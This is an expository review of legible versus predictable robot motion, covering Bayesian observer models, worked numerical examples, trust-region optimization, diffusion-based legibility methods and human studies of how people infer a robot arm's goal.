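# Legible robot motion and the robot's model of how people infer its goal

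## Legible motion, predictable motion and the observer the robot has in mind

A robot arm starts to reach toward two objects that sit close together on a table, a red one on the left and a green one on the right. A person working at the same table wants to know which object it is reaching for before the hand gets there. Some robots can announce their choice by speech or gaze, but with the many that cannot, the person has to infer it from the movement alone. Researchers in legible robot motion study how a robot should move so that people can tell early what it is trying to do. In what follows, the actor is the agent that moves, usually a robot, and the observer is the person who watches and infers its goal.

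If the arm reaches straight for the green object, the observer learns little at first, because the red object is so close that the first half of the path would suit either. If the arm swings out to the right first, the path is longer, but the observer can tell almost at once that it is going for the green object, because this would be an odd way to reach the red one.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) formally defines the difference. Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The straight reach is predictable because anyone who knew in advance that the arm was going for the green object would expect it, but it is a poor way to show an uninformed person where the hand is heading.

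The word "legible" comes from writing, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use handwriting to explain the contrast between legible and predictable motion. People take some trouble to write clearly for someone else but fall back on habit in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the everyday scrawl and be surprised by careful script, even though it is easier to read. In the 2014 experiments, people who watched videos of a reach along a bent path tended to name the right object sooner than people who watched a direct one, though the difference was small.

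Before 2013, many roboticists assumed that a robot would make its intentions clear if it moved as people expected. In 2010, Beetz and colleagues pursued legibility through predictability, using learning from demonstrations. The same year, Mainprice and colleagues planned handovers that kept the motion where the receiver could see it. In 2011, Gielniak and Thomaz borrowed anticipation from film animation, the preparatory movement that shows an audience what a character is about to do. Any of these methods may help an observer, but none has the robot calculate what the observer will conclude. Dragan and her co-authors added that calculation.

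The older assumption holds in some places. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give the example of a corridor with a destination at each end. The efficient path to one end makes no sense as a path to the other, so the expected movement is also the most legible one. The assumption fails when the efficient path to one goal is also a reasonable start toward another. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, call a scene ambiguous if, while the robot follows its most efficient path, the probability the observer assigns to the true goal does not exceed the probability of some other goal by a chosen margin. Their robot exaggerates its motion only in ambiguous scenes. Elsewhere it takes the short path, since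 a detour would use time and energy without giving the observer new information.

### How people get from a movement to a goal

Inferring a goal from an action is harder than it feels. Csibra and Gergely, the psychologists from whom the roboticists took the distinction between the two inferences, give an example in *'Obsessed with goals'* (2007). A friend in a kitchen pours water from a bottle into a cup. She might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or take a drink. The observer can't tell which from the pouring alone and has to make a further assumption.

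Robotics borrowed an assumption called the principle of rational action. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) state that a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal under the circumstances. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) state the principle as the assumption that actions serve to bring about goals by the most efficient means available.

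Much of the evidence comes from infants. Nine- and twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly reached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle, until the scene was familiar. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the straight path, even though they had already seen the jump many times. They seem to have expected the efficient route and found the needless detour odd. The same researchers got similar results after removing every cue that the circle was alive, and in 2005 Kamewari and colleagues extended the finding to a humanoid robot. These results give some reason to think people apply the principle to machines as well.

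The principle also creates a problem for a robot that exaggerates its movements. Schachner and Carey (2013) observe that if a movement is an inefficient way to achieve a possible goal, the inefficiency counts as evidence against that goal. They add that people everywhere also watch dance and ritual, where the movement does not fit this pattern. A wide swing of the arm helps only while the observer still sees it as a reach.

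Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Planning runs from a goal to the actions that reach it cheaply. Inverse planning runs backwards. The observer considers each possible goal in turn, judges how probable the movement would be if the actor were pursuing it, and weighs the goals against each other by Bayes' rule:

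P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the observer's belief in a goal after watching the movement, and P(goal) is that belief beforehand. The middle term is the probability that an actor with that goal would move this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer calculates the product for every candidate goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Goyal and colleagues describe legible motion as maximizing the left-hand side for the true goal, and predictable motion as maximizing the middle term for that goal.

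Some invented numbers show how much predictability and legibility can differ. Suppose the observer starts out thinking green and red equally likely, and the opening of the straight reach has a probability of 0.50 if the arm is going to green and 0.45 if it is going to red. The belief in green is then 0.50 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53, barely higher than at the start. Suppose the bent opening is much less expected, with a probability of 0.20 for green and 0.02 for red. It still raises the belief in green to 0.20 divided by 0.22, or about 0.91. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so an opening a thousand times less probable under both goals would give the same 0.91, although a real person might by then doubt that the arm was going for either object.

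Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. While the dot was on essentially the shortest path to two of the goals, people gave those two similar ratings. Once it had passed the obstacle and stepped toward one of them, people were no longer unsure. They also considered routes the dot had not taken, so when it went around a wall that had a gap in it, they rated the goal through the gap as less likely.

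The ratings correlated at 0.97 with a version of the model in which the actor may change its goal on the way, and at 0.82 with a version in which it keeps one goal throughout, as the calculation that Dragan and Srinivasa gave their robots assumes. This assumption probably matters little for a short reach, because the two versions disagreed mainly about paths that changed direction. A crude rule based only on the dot's latest step also did very well, at 0.96. It failed where the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not, and those are the cases that matter for a robot meant to reveal its goal at the start of a movement. The ratings were for movements in a maze seen from above, with the goals marked by letters, which is a much less cluttered setting than a kitchen.

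### Wrong about the actor, wrong about the observer

Goal inference can fail because the observer misunderstands the actor. The early plan-recognition programs that Baker and colleagues review relied on scripts and task hierarchies. A program with no script for what somebody is doing can only match the behaviour to the wrong script or find no match. People make similar mistakes. Csibra and Gergely noted in 2007 that an observer who knows too little about the constraints on the actor or the situation may attribute the wrong goal.

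Robots that watch people can make this error too. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. Here the robot is the observer, and it is wrong about which options the shopper was choosing between. Most research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's objective from its behaviour, also has a machine as the observer.

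With legible motion the robot is the actor, and the observer, rather than the robot, may infer the wrong goal. To choose its movement, the robot needs an observer model, an internal model of how the observer infers goals from movement. An observer-model mismatch is a difference between that model and how the real observer infers goals. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) covers inference in both directions within one framework. Robots have to infer people's internal states, people have to infer the robot's, and the robot's actions affect whether people infer correctly.

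An actor with a wrong model of its observer changes its movement to suit that model, whereas a mistaken observer forms a false belief about a movement that the actor may have made for unrelated reasons. A robot arm that swings wide to make its goal clear to an imagined observer takes a longer and stranger path than a direct reach, and the real observer may find it more misleading.

A good observer model includes what the observer believes, even if those beliefs are false. Suppose a person wrongly thinks the arm cannot reach the red object. If the robot's observer model includes this belief, the arm can go straight for the green object. Otherwise, the arm will take an exaggerated detour to rule out the red object, which the person had never considered a possible goal.

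*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) says that the probabilities an observer actually assigns to the robot's possible goals are impractical to obtain directly, so it approximates them from positions, without velocity. If people take a slowing hand as a sign that it is about to arrive, the approximation will miss that cue.

### What the robot has to assume

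*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) points out that methods for legible motion differ in what the robot is trying to communicate, how the observer is assumed to make inferences, and what information the observer has. Mistakes are easier to trace if we divide the observer model a little further, into five parts, any of which the robot can get wrong.

- The expected cost, written C, is the quantity that the observer, on the robot's assumption, thinks the robot minimizes. Path length is a common choice. C determines which movement the observer should expect for each goal. A person who expects the arm to keep well clear of other objects has a different C, and may take a wide swing for ordinary caution.

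- The candidate goals are the goals among which the observer is supposedly choosing. For the arm they are the two objects, but the person may have a third thing in mind, or suspect that the arm is going for neither. The set can also contain the wrong sort of goal. A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway may care less about its destination, Goyal and colleagues argue, than about the side on which it will pass. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that share control with a user and have no goal of their own. What such a robot has to make clear is its belief about the user's goal.

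- Perception covers what the observer can see from where they are, and whether they are looking. A swing to the right that is plain from above may be hard to make out for someone sitting in line with it.

- Reasoning is the step from what the observer saw to what they believe. Most models use Bayes' rule together with a rationality parameter, a number that sets how sharply the modelled observer's belief favours the goal that best explains the movement. Goyal and colleagues use a number of this kind to stand for inattention. At its extreme, the modelled pedestrian holds every goal equally likely however the robot moves. A person who was looking at a phone and a person who looked but drew only weak conclusions then come out the same in the model, though they would need different remedies.

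- The last part is what the observer believes about the actor's intentions and abilities. The usual assumption is that the observer takes the robot to be simply getting on with its task. Someone who suspects that the robot is trying to show them something may read the same swing differently. As for abilities, Dragan and Srinivasa note that what people think a robot can do influences both the movement they expect from it and the goals they attribute to it, so a mistake about perceived ability can turn up as a mistake about the expected cost or the candidate goals.

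## How a robot computes a legible motion

Dragan and Srinivasa make a simple choice for each of the five parts. Their observer thinks the robot minimizes a cost C, picks the robot's goal from a list, sees the whole movement, reasons by Bayes' rule, and assumes the robot is simply doing its task. The robot knows both C and the list. With these choices, the robot can calculate how strongly the observer should believe in each goal at every moment of a movement, then search for a movement that raises the belief in its true goal early.

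### From expected cost to belief

Bayes' rule requires the probability that a robot with a given goal would move the way the observer has just seen it move. Dragan and Srinivasa start with the probability of a complete path. The observer expects the cheapest path, but one that differed from it by a centimetre would hardly surprise them. Every path should therefore have some probability, and costlier paths should have less. Dragan and Srinivasa let the probability fall exponentially as the cost rises:

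P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

Here exp(−C) is the number e raised to the power −C, so each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7.

Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, explains the exponential using the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the observer expects the robot's paths to have a certain average cost and knows nothing else about them. Many probability distributions fit that average. The principle selects the one that adds no further assumptions, which has the form exp(−λC). The value of λ depends on the average the observer expects. An observer who expects a nearly perfect robot has a large λ and finds even slightly wasteful paths improbable. λ serves as the rationality parameter, and Dragan absorbs it into C, which amounts to choosing the units for cost.

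The observer has seen only part of the path, from the start S to the robot's present position Q. To find how probable that part is for a robot heading to goal G, Dragan and Srinivasa take all the paths that begin with the observed stretch and end at G, and compare their total probability with that of all paths from S to G:

P(S→Q | G) = exp(−C(S→Q)) × [sum of exp(−C) over all paths from Q to G] / [sum of exp(−C) over all paths from S to G]

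The observed stretch has a factor of its own because the cost of a path is the cost of its two stretches added together.

The sums are integrals because there are infinitely many paths. A computer can calculate them exactly for a dot moving in a small flat space, but this takes too long for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa use Laplace's method, a standard approximation that replaces each sum with the contribution of its lowest-cost path. This works because the exponential makes high-cost paths count for very little, so most of the total comes from paths close to the best one. The total is roughly exp(−cost of the best path) multiplied by a factor that is larger when cost rises more slowly around that path. If C is a quadratic function of the path, this factor is the same for every goal and cancels. With other costs it may not cancel, and leaving it out ignores whether a goal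 has many remaining routes of nearly equal cost or only one.

Write V_G(X) for the least cost of getting from a point X to the goal G. The approximation then gives

P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

The robot has already paid C(S→Q), and that amount is the same whichever goal it is heading for. It therefore disappears when the observer rescales the beliefs to add up to one:

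P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

The difference V_G(S) − V_G(Q) is how much V_G has fallen since the robot set off, so it measures the robot's progress toward G. If all goals were equally likely beforehand, the modelled observer thinks the robot is most likely heading for the goal it has made the most progress toward.

The cost of the motion so far cancels, so a detour does not count against any particular object, just as only the ratio of the two probabilities mattered in the earlier example of the arm. Dragan allows C to differ between goals, and then this cost no longer cancels, but the examples and experiments use the same C for every goal.

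### Two goals, worked through

Suppose a robot's hand starts at the point (0, 0) on a table. Its true goal is an object at (1, 4), ahead and slightly to the right. Another object is at (−1, 4), equally far to the left. The observer expects short paths, so C is path length. At first, the observer considers the two objects equally likely to be the goal.

Both objects are 4.12 units from the start. Halfway along the straight path to the true goal, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.06 units from the true goal and 2.50 from the other object. It has moved 2.06 units closer to the true goal and 1.62 closer to the other. The modelled observer's belief in the true goal is therefore exp(2.06) / (exp(2.06) + exp(1.62)), or 0.61, which is not much above the 0.5 of an undecided observer.

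If the hand passes through (1, 2) instead, the true goal lies straight ahead at a distance of 2.00 and the other object is 2.83 away, which brings the belief to 0.70. A hand that swings out as far as (3, 2) is 2.83 from the true goal, farther than on either of the other paths, and 4.47 from the other object. The belief rises to 0.84 because the wider swing adds more to the hand's distance from the other object than to its distance from the true goal.

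The slight bend adds nine percentage points to the belief at the halfway point while lengthening the whole path by only 3%, from 4.12 to 4.24. The wide swing adds another fourteen points, but the path becomes more than 50% longer, at 6.43. To the observer, the slightly bent path is also nearly as likely as the straight one, since exp(−4.24) is 89% of exp(−4.12), while the wide path is only about a tenth as likely.

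These beliefs depend on the units of cost, and so on the rationality parameter, so they don't measure the share of people who would guess correctly. If the observer weighs each unit of length twice as heavily, the three beliefs become 0.71, 0.84 and 0.96. The order stays the same, but the observer seems much surer. With the original units, no position can be more than two units closer to one object than to the other, because the objects are two units apart. The belief therefore can never exceed 0.88, even when the hand is touching the object and a real observer would be certain.

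The size of the scene matters for the same reason. Halving all the distances in the scene lowers the belief halfway along the straight path from 0.61 to 0.55. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found the same effect with a different cost function: a robot reaching for a nearby object has to exaggerate its motion more, because switching to the other object would still add little to the motion's cost.

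### Scoring a whole path

A belief at one moment does not tell the robot whether a path is legible, since legibility requires the observer to be right early on. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore average the belief in the true goal G* over the whole movement and give the early moments more weight:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. It falls steadily from T at the start to zero at the end, so the score barely increases if an observer works out the goal only as the hand arrives. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

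The table gives this score for the three paths in the example, assuming that the hand moves in a straight line at a steady speed along each half of the path and that the two halves take equal time.

| Position at half time | Belief in the true goal there | Total path length | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight path | 0.61 | 4.12 | 0.58 |
| (1, 2), slight bend | 0.70 | 4.24 | 0.62 |
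| (3, 2), wide swing | 0.84 | 6.43 | 0.72 |

Length does not enter the score except through the observer's beliefs. A robot that used the score alone would choose the wide swing.

### How the exaggeration appears

Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 method starts with the predictable path and improves it in small steps. The program represents the path as a series of waypoints. At each step, it calculates how a small shift of each waypoint would change the score, then moves the waypoints in the direction that raises it. This procedure is called gradient ascent. Moving each waypoint independently could put kinks in the path, so the program spreads each change along the rest of the path, which bends as a whole while its two ends stay fixed.

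In the examples, the cost is half the squared speed, added up over the movement. A straight line at constant speed minimizes this cost. V_G has a simple formula for this cost, which makes the calculation fast.

With two goals, the push on a waypoint at time t is proportional to a product of three things:

f(t) × p(1 − p) × (slope of V for the other goal − slope of V for the true goal)

Here p is the observer's belief in the true goal at that moment. The weight f(t) makes the push stronger early in the movement. The push also scales with p(1 − p), which is largest when the observer is undecided, at p = 0.5, and shrinks as they become sure. The difference in slopes gives the direction of the push. For the squared-speed cost, this direction is the same everywhere, from the other goal toward the true one. In the example, the program therefore pushes every waypoint between start and goal to the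 right, and the path bulges that way.

Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them easier to read, and exaggeration is one of the twelve principles of animation associated with Disney. The robot exaggerates without being given this principle because it compares goals, and the quickest way to raise the belief in one object is to make the other look like a poor explanation. The push never reverses direction, so with this cost the bulge can grow without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa cap it with a trust region that keeps C at or below β.

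Exaggerating the motion does not help when the goal lies between two others. Suppose a third object stands at (0, 4), midway between the first two, and is the robot's goal. Halfway along the straight path, at (0, 2), the belief in the middle object is 0.36, against 0.32 for each of its neighbours. If the hand bends right to (0.5, 2), the motion looks more like a reach for the right-hand object, so the belief in that object rises to 0.40 and the belief in the middle one falls to 0.35. Bending left does the same for the left-hand object. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to a middle goal was the predictable one. Even on that path, the modelled observer remains unsure for a long time, and no choice of movement within the plane can change this much. The robot would need another way to communicate, or somebody would have to move the objects.

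The arrangement of the scene also affects how far the path bends and where. When Dragan and Srinivasa put the two goals closer together, the path bent more after the same thousand steps of optimization. When they changed f(t), the bulge moved earlier or later. When they added an obstacle and a penalty for coming near it, the program moved the path much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, in order to separate the two goals. This is a drawback because people who see a robot skirt a wall may worry about the wall instead of working out which object the robot is reaching for.

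Gradient ascent can also stop at a path that no small change improves, even though a very different path might score higher. Dragan and Srinivasa obtained different results from different starting paths. Starting from the predictable path is convenient but does not guarantee the best result. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* replaces gradient ascent with STOMP, a planner that tries random variations of a path and so does not need a gradient.

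For a real arm, the hardest part is often computing V_G, the remaining cost to goal G. Dragan and Srinivasa ran their method on an arm with seven joints, using squared joint speeds as the cost, and it ran in real time because the formula for V_G stayed simple. The hand's path bulged much like the paths on the flat table. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since nobody had established that people expect an arm to minimize that cost. With obstacles and many joints, there is usually no formula, so the robot has to approximate V_G for every candidate goal. A crude approximation may be good enough if it preserves the comparison between goals.

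Some robots can't plan the whole path in advance, because a person keeps changing what the robot has to do. The assistive arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy* has to respond to a joystick as the user moves it. At each moment it considers a set of directions close to the direct one. For each direction it compares how probable the movement would be for someone pursuing the inferred goal and for someone pursuing the most easily confused alternative:

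log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | strongest alternative)

The arm adds this difference, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to a measure of how close the action brings it to the goal, and moves in the direction with the highest total. Setting the weight to zero gives ordinary assistance. The 2013 score rewards early clarity, but here the legible movement is strongest late, because the user guides the first part of the approach and the robot takes more control when it is confident and near the goal. For hallway robots, Goyal and colleagues (2026) keep the 2013 score's emphasis on early moments, with a weight that falls steadily over time, because a pedestrian must decide quickly which way to step.

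### The first test with people

Dragan and colleagues published the first test of the model in March 2013. They asked whether a path that scores higher on legibility is easier for people to read, and whether one that scores higher on predictability is closer to what people expect. According to Dragan, the researchers designed the paths by hand, rather than with an optimizer, so that one scored higher on predictability and the other on legibility. The experiment therefore tested the scores, and a later study tested the method for generating paths.

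The task was again to reach for one of two objects standing close together. In the videos, a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human each performed it along a direct path and along a path that swung to the right. For HERB, the researchers kept the timing, elbow position and finger movement the same on both paths. They cropped out the human's head so that viewers could not follow the person's gaze, and they slowed the videos down so that differences in reaction time would matter less.

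The researchers recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They discarded the answers of anyone who failed an attention question, such as what colour the dot was. Separate groups judged predictability and legibility.

In the predictability part, participants saw the character at rest, were told its goal, and drew the path they imagined it would take. They then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement matched what they had imagined. Each participant saw both paths for one character, in varying order. They rated the direct path 0.8 points higher on average, a statistically significant difference (p < .001).

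The average result did not hold for every character. It was clear for the dot, but people found HERB's bent path at least as expected as the direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the human arm as a success, but they report a p-value of 0.28 for it, which would normally mean no reliable difference. This may be a misprint for 0.028.

In the legibility part, each participant saw only one path by one character and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa gave wrong answers a score of zero and right answers a higher score the earlier they came. The bent paths averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73 (p = .019). Someone who ignored the movement and guessed at a random moment would average 2.5, so people learned a good deal even from the direct paths.

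Scoring every wrong answer as zero assumes the viewer would have stayed wrong until the end, although the hand would soon have shown them the right answer. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the chance of a correct inference at each moment, assuming that everyone starts with an even chance and knows the answer by the end. The bent path also did better throughout on this estimate. The advantage looked large for the dot and HERB and smaller for the human. Viewers of the human's bent reach were usually right but took longer to commit to an answer, perhaps because people have firm expectations about human arms and hesitate when one moves oddly. That explanation is tentative, since the statistical test found no reliable difference among the characters.

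Both effects were small. The choice of path accounted for 2% of the variation in people's answers for both predictability and legibility (eta squared = .02 for each). The rest came from other sources, including differences between people. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost C for each observer.

The choice of paths may have contributed. For HERB, the model gave the bent path a legibility score of 0.67 and the direct path 0.63. This gap is about the same as the one between the straight path and the slight bend in the worked example, so even a perfect model would have predicted only a modest advantage. The target was also the right-hand object in every video. The experiment gives fair support for the direction of the effect in one scene, but it cannot establish how much legible motion helps in general.

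### Learning to generate legible motion

Gradient ascent requires someone to write down C and a way to calculate V_G. Recent systems learn from recorded movements instead, usually with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise. During training, engineers add random noise to recorded movements and the network learns to predict the added noise. To produce a new movement, the program starts with pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise in small steps until a usable movement remains. If the network also receives a goal as input, the movement will lead to that goal.

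*Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) steers such a network toward legibility without further training. At each step, the program makes separate predictions of the noise for the true goal, for the other goal, and for no particular goal. It then steers toward the first prediction and away from the other two, mostly away from the one for the other goal. This kind of steering is known to favour outputs that a classifier would label correctly with high confidence. Bronars and colleagues treat the human observer as the classifier, so its confidence corresponds to Dragan and Srinivasa's probability of the true goal given the movement. However, their version considers only the latest stretch of the movement, rather than the whole movement so far.

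The steering is strongest at the beginning and weakens over time, much as f(t) gives early moments more weight. Strong steering throughout the motion carried the arm into positions that its training examples did not cover, and the arm often failed to recover. With the steering reduced over time, a real arm reached its block in 97% of attempts, the same as with the ordinary diffusion model. Its legibility rose from 0.42 with the ordinary model to 0.68, on a scale running from the least to the most legible training example.

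In this approach, the demonstrations replace C. The reaches people recorded for the left block set the standard for what such a reach looks like. An observer who expects the robot to move differently from how people operated it during recording will not share that standard.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a setting that controls how legible the motion is. At 1 the robot moves as legibly as it can, at 0 it is meant to be predictable, and at −1 it is as ambiguous as possible, which could be useful against an opponent. To define this scale, the researchers generated many curved paths to each goal and scored each path by summing the logarithm of the observer's belief in the true goal along it, weighting early points most. They then ranked the paths by score and rescaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1. One network learned to generate a rough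 path for any setting, and another learned to turn that path into robot actions.

The score closely resembles the 2013 one, with two changes. It uses logarithms, so a moment when the observer would give the true goal almost no probability counts much more heavily than in an ordinary average. It also bases the observer's belief only on the hand's current position, while Dragan and Srinivasa's formula uses progress since the start. The label "predictable" for the middle of the dial overstates what the ranking measures. A path falls there because its legibility is middling, and the ranking doesn't measure whether an observer who knew the goal would expect that path. In simulated reaching tasks, the system matched *Legibility Diffuser* at the top of the dial and changed smoothly as the setting went down.

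Jacquet Crétides and colleagues (2026) built the robot that exaggerates only in ambiguous scenes. They train an ordinary diffusion model on 200 demonstrations and freeze it. One small add-on network learns from the most legible fifth of the demonstrations, and another from the most efficient fifth. The program draws an ellipse around the route to the true goal, which avoids calculating an observer's beliefs while the robot is working. If another goal falls inside the ellipse, the program treats the scene as ambiguous and switches from the efficient network to the legible one.

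In ambiguous block-reaching scenes, the switching system kept the robot farther from the wrong block than the unmodified model did, scoring 0.70 against 0.52. *Legibility Diffuser* scored 0.89, but its efficiency fell to 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the switching system. In unambiguous scenes, the switching system was the most efficient of the three. It is limited by its examples, so it is unlikely to produce a path more legible than the best of them.

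These figures measure distance rather than belief. Both Bronars and colleagues and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues quote the 2013 score as the definition of legibility, then evaluate their robots by adding up the distance to the wrong goal at each moment, divided by the time elapsed. The two measures usually agree for a reach between two nearby blocks, but they can differ. If the hand in the worked example backed away from the table to (0, −4), it would be 8.06 units from the wrong object, which would raise its distance score. But it would be just as far from the right object, and the modelled observer's belief would still be 0.50. Training on sensible demonstrations makes such a retreat unlikely, but a higher distance score alone does not mean an observer would know the goal sooner. None of the three diffusion studies asked people to watch the robot and infer its goal.

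## When exaggeration stops helping

In 2013 Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that a robot maximizing the legibility score may never reach a point where it has exaggerated enough. They proved this for a scene with two goals and the squared-speed cost. With that cost, the remaining cost V_G(X) grows with the square of the distance from X to the goal G, so its slope at X is proportional to X − G. When the program subtracts the slope for the true goal from the slope for the other goal, the hand's own position drops out:

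(X − other goal) − (X − true goal) = true goal − other goal

The push therefore always points away from the other goal and reaches zero only at an infinite distance, where C is infinite too. Each step raises the score slightly but also raises C, which makes the path less expected.

In the worked example, where the cost is path length, more exaggeration keeps raising the score too, although the gains soon become tiny. If the hand passes through (10, 2) at half time, its path is 19.4 units long, nearly five times the direct one, and the halfway belief rises from 0.84 for the wide swing to 0.88. A robot guided only by the score would still choose the longer path.

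A person watching would probably think something had gone wrong. The observer model leaves out this possibility because the cost of the motion so far cancels out, and the calculation divides all the belief between the two objects, however strange the route. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that when a motion becomes very strange, real observers may stop comparing goals and decide that the robot is malfunctioning, or that it is pursuing none of the goals, which Dragan calls the "something else" hypothesis.

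### Letting the observer doubt both goals

Adding the missing hypothesis to the worked example shows how much it matters. Suppose the observer has a third explanation, "neither goal", with a weight of 0.1 however the hand moves, since a robot that is broken or busy with something else might move in any way. No experiment has measured this weight, and the 0.1 is invented for illustration. Each object has a weight of exp(−extra path length), where the extra path length is the distance the hand has already travelled, plus the straight distance left to the object, minus the direct distance from the start to the object. An object that the hand is approaching by the shortest route has a weight of 1. The observer's belief in each explanation is its weight divided by the total.

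| Position at half time | True goal, two explanations | True goal, three explanations | Other object | Neither goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight path | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| (1, 2), slight bend | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| (3, 2), wide swing | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

The slight bend still beats the straight path, but the wide swing is now the worst of the three. By half time on the wide swing, the hand has travelled 3.61 units and has 2.83 left to the true goal, for a total 2.31 units longer than the direct distance. The true goal's weight has therefore fallen to about 0.10, level with "neither goal". The true goal remains five times as likely as the other object, but neither object explains the motion well any more.

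The cost so far no longer cancels, because it lowers the weights of the two objects but not the weight of the third explanation. As a result, there is a best amount of exaggeration. The halfway belief peaks at about 0.68 when the hand passes roughly 1.6 units to the right of its start, on a path 13% longer than the direct one. The best amount depends heavily on how ready the observer is to doubt both goals. If the third explanation had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the belief would be 0.77 for the wide swing and 0.69 for the slight bend, so the wide swing would again be better.

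Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, build a third explanation of this kind into the observer model. Their observer holds several hypotheses about the robot, plus an extra one that the robot matches none of the others. Under this extra hypothesis, every possible behaviour has the same small probability, as if the robot were moving at random. The observer initially considers this hypothesis less likely than the others.

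Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the effect with an office robot whose supervisor thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. One very roundabout route makes no sense for delivering mail, so it is the best signal for coffee under the older definition of legibility. They point out that this definition gives the unknown explanation a prior probability of zero, so strange behaviour can never raise it. With any prior above zero, the roundabout route mostly convinces the supervisor that they have misunderstood the robot. A route that is efficient for delivering coffee but inefficient for delivering mail is a better signal. They derive from this that, in their model, any plan the observer cannot explain is also illegible.

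### The trust region

Dragan and Srinivasa left their observer model as it was and restricted the motion instead. The optimizer may raise the legibility score only while

C(path) ≤ β

The paths that satisfy this condition are called a trust region, because the observer model is trusted only inside it. No path in the region is very unexpected, so the observer should still be comparing the listed goals.

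Dragan's thesis explains that limiting the cost of the whole path also limits belief in the "something else" hypothesis at every moment along it, because no opening stretch can have more excess cost than the whole path. In the illustration, a path of at most 5.04 units is at most 0.92 units longer than the direct one. The true goal's weight therefore never falls below 0.40, and "neither goal", with its weight of 0.1, never gets more than a fifth of the belief.

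While the path is below the limit, the optimizer takes the same steps as before. Once the path reaches the limit, each step has three parts. The program calculates the ordinary push toward higher legibility, then removes the part of that push that would change C. Finally it adds a small correction in case the path has strayed from the limit, which can happen because the program treats C as a straight slope near the current path. From then on the path can change its shape but not its cost, so it can only shift the exaggeration to wherever that raises the score most. The same step follows from maximizing

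Legibility − μC

where μ is a price on unexpectedness that the program sets just high enough to hold the path at the limit.

With the squared-speed cost and two goals, the push toward more exaggeration never disappears, so an optimizer that runs long enough tends to end up at the trust region's limit, β. How far the hand swings then depends mainly on β, and a robot with only a trust region relies on someone having chosen the right value. In the illustration with a third explanation, however, the belief itself begins to fall when the hand goes too far.

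### How far people could follow

Dragan and Srinivasa ran an experiment to test whether such a value exists. They computed seven paths for a dot moving toward one of two goals: the predictable path, labelled β = 0 for convenience, and the optimized paths for β = 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They predicted that legibility would rise with β at first and then fall.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person watched one path in a slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa scored the answers as in the first test of the model, giving higher scores to earlier correct answers. They kept 297 responses after exclusions.

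The first half of the prediction held. Every path with β at 20 or above was significantly more legible than the predictable path (p ≤ .001), and the average score was highest at β = 40. In their 2014 account, Dragan and Srinivasa report that β explained about 20% of the variation in scores, ten times as much as the choice of path had explained in the first test. Part of this improvement may come from using a dot instead of HERB, since the assumed cost function fits what people expect of a dot better than what they expect of HERB. The seven paths also covered a wider range of exaggeration than HERB's two.

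The second half of the prediction failed. The average stopped rising beyond β = 40, but it did not fall significantly, even at 320. Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how large a fall could have gone undetected, and found that the difference between 40 and 320 was significantly less than 2.81 points (p = .05). The averages lay between 15 and 27 points, so a large fall is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

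Individual scores showed that people who saw the most exaggerated paths rarely stopped the video in the middle. Some answered almost at once, and the rest waited until the end, when the dot reached its goal. Those who answered early never had to make sense of the strange part that followed, so the score could stay high even if the middle of the motion was baffling.

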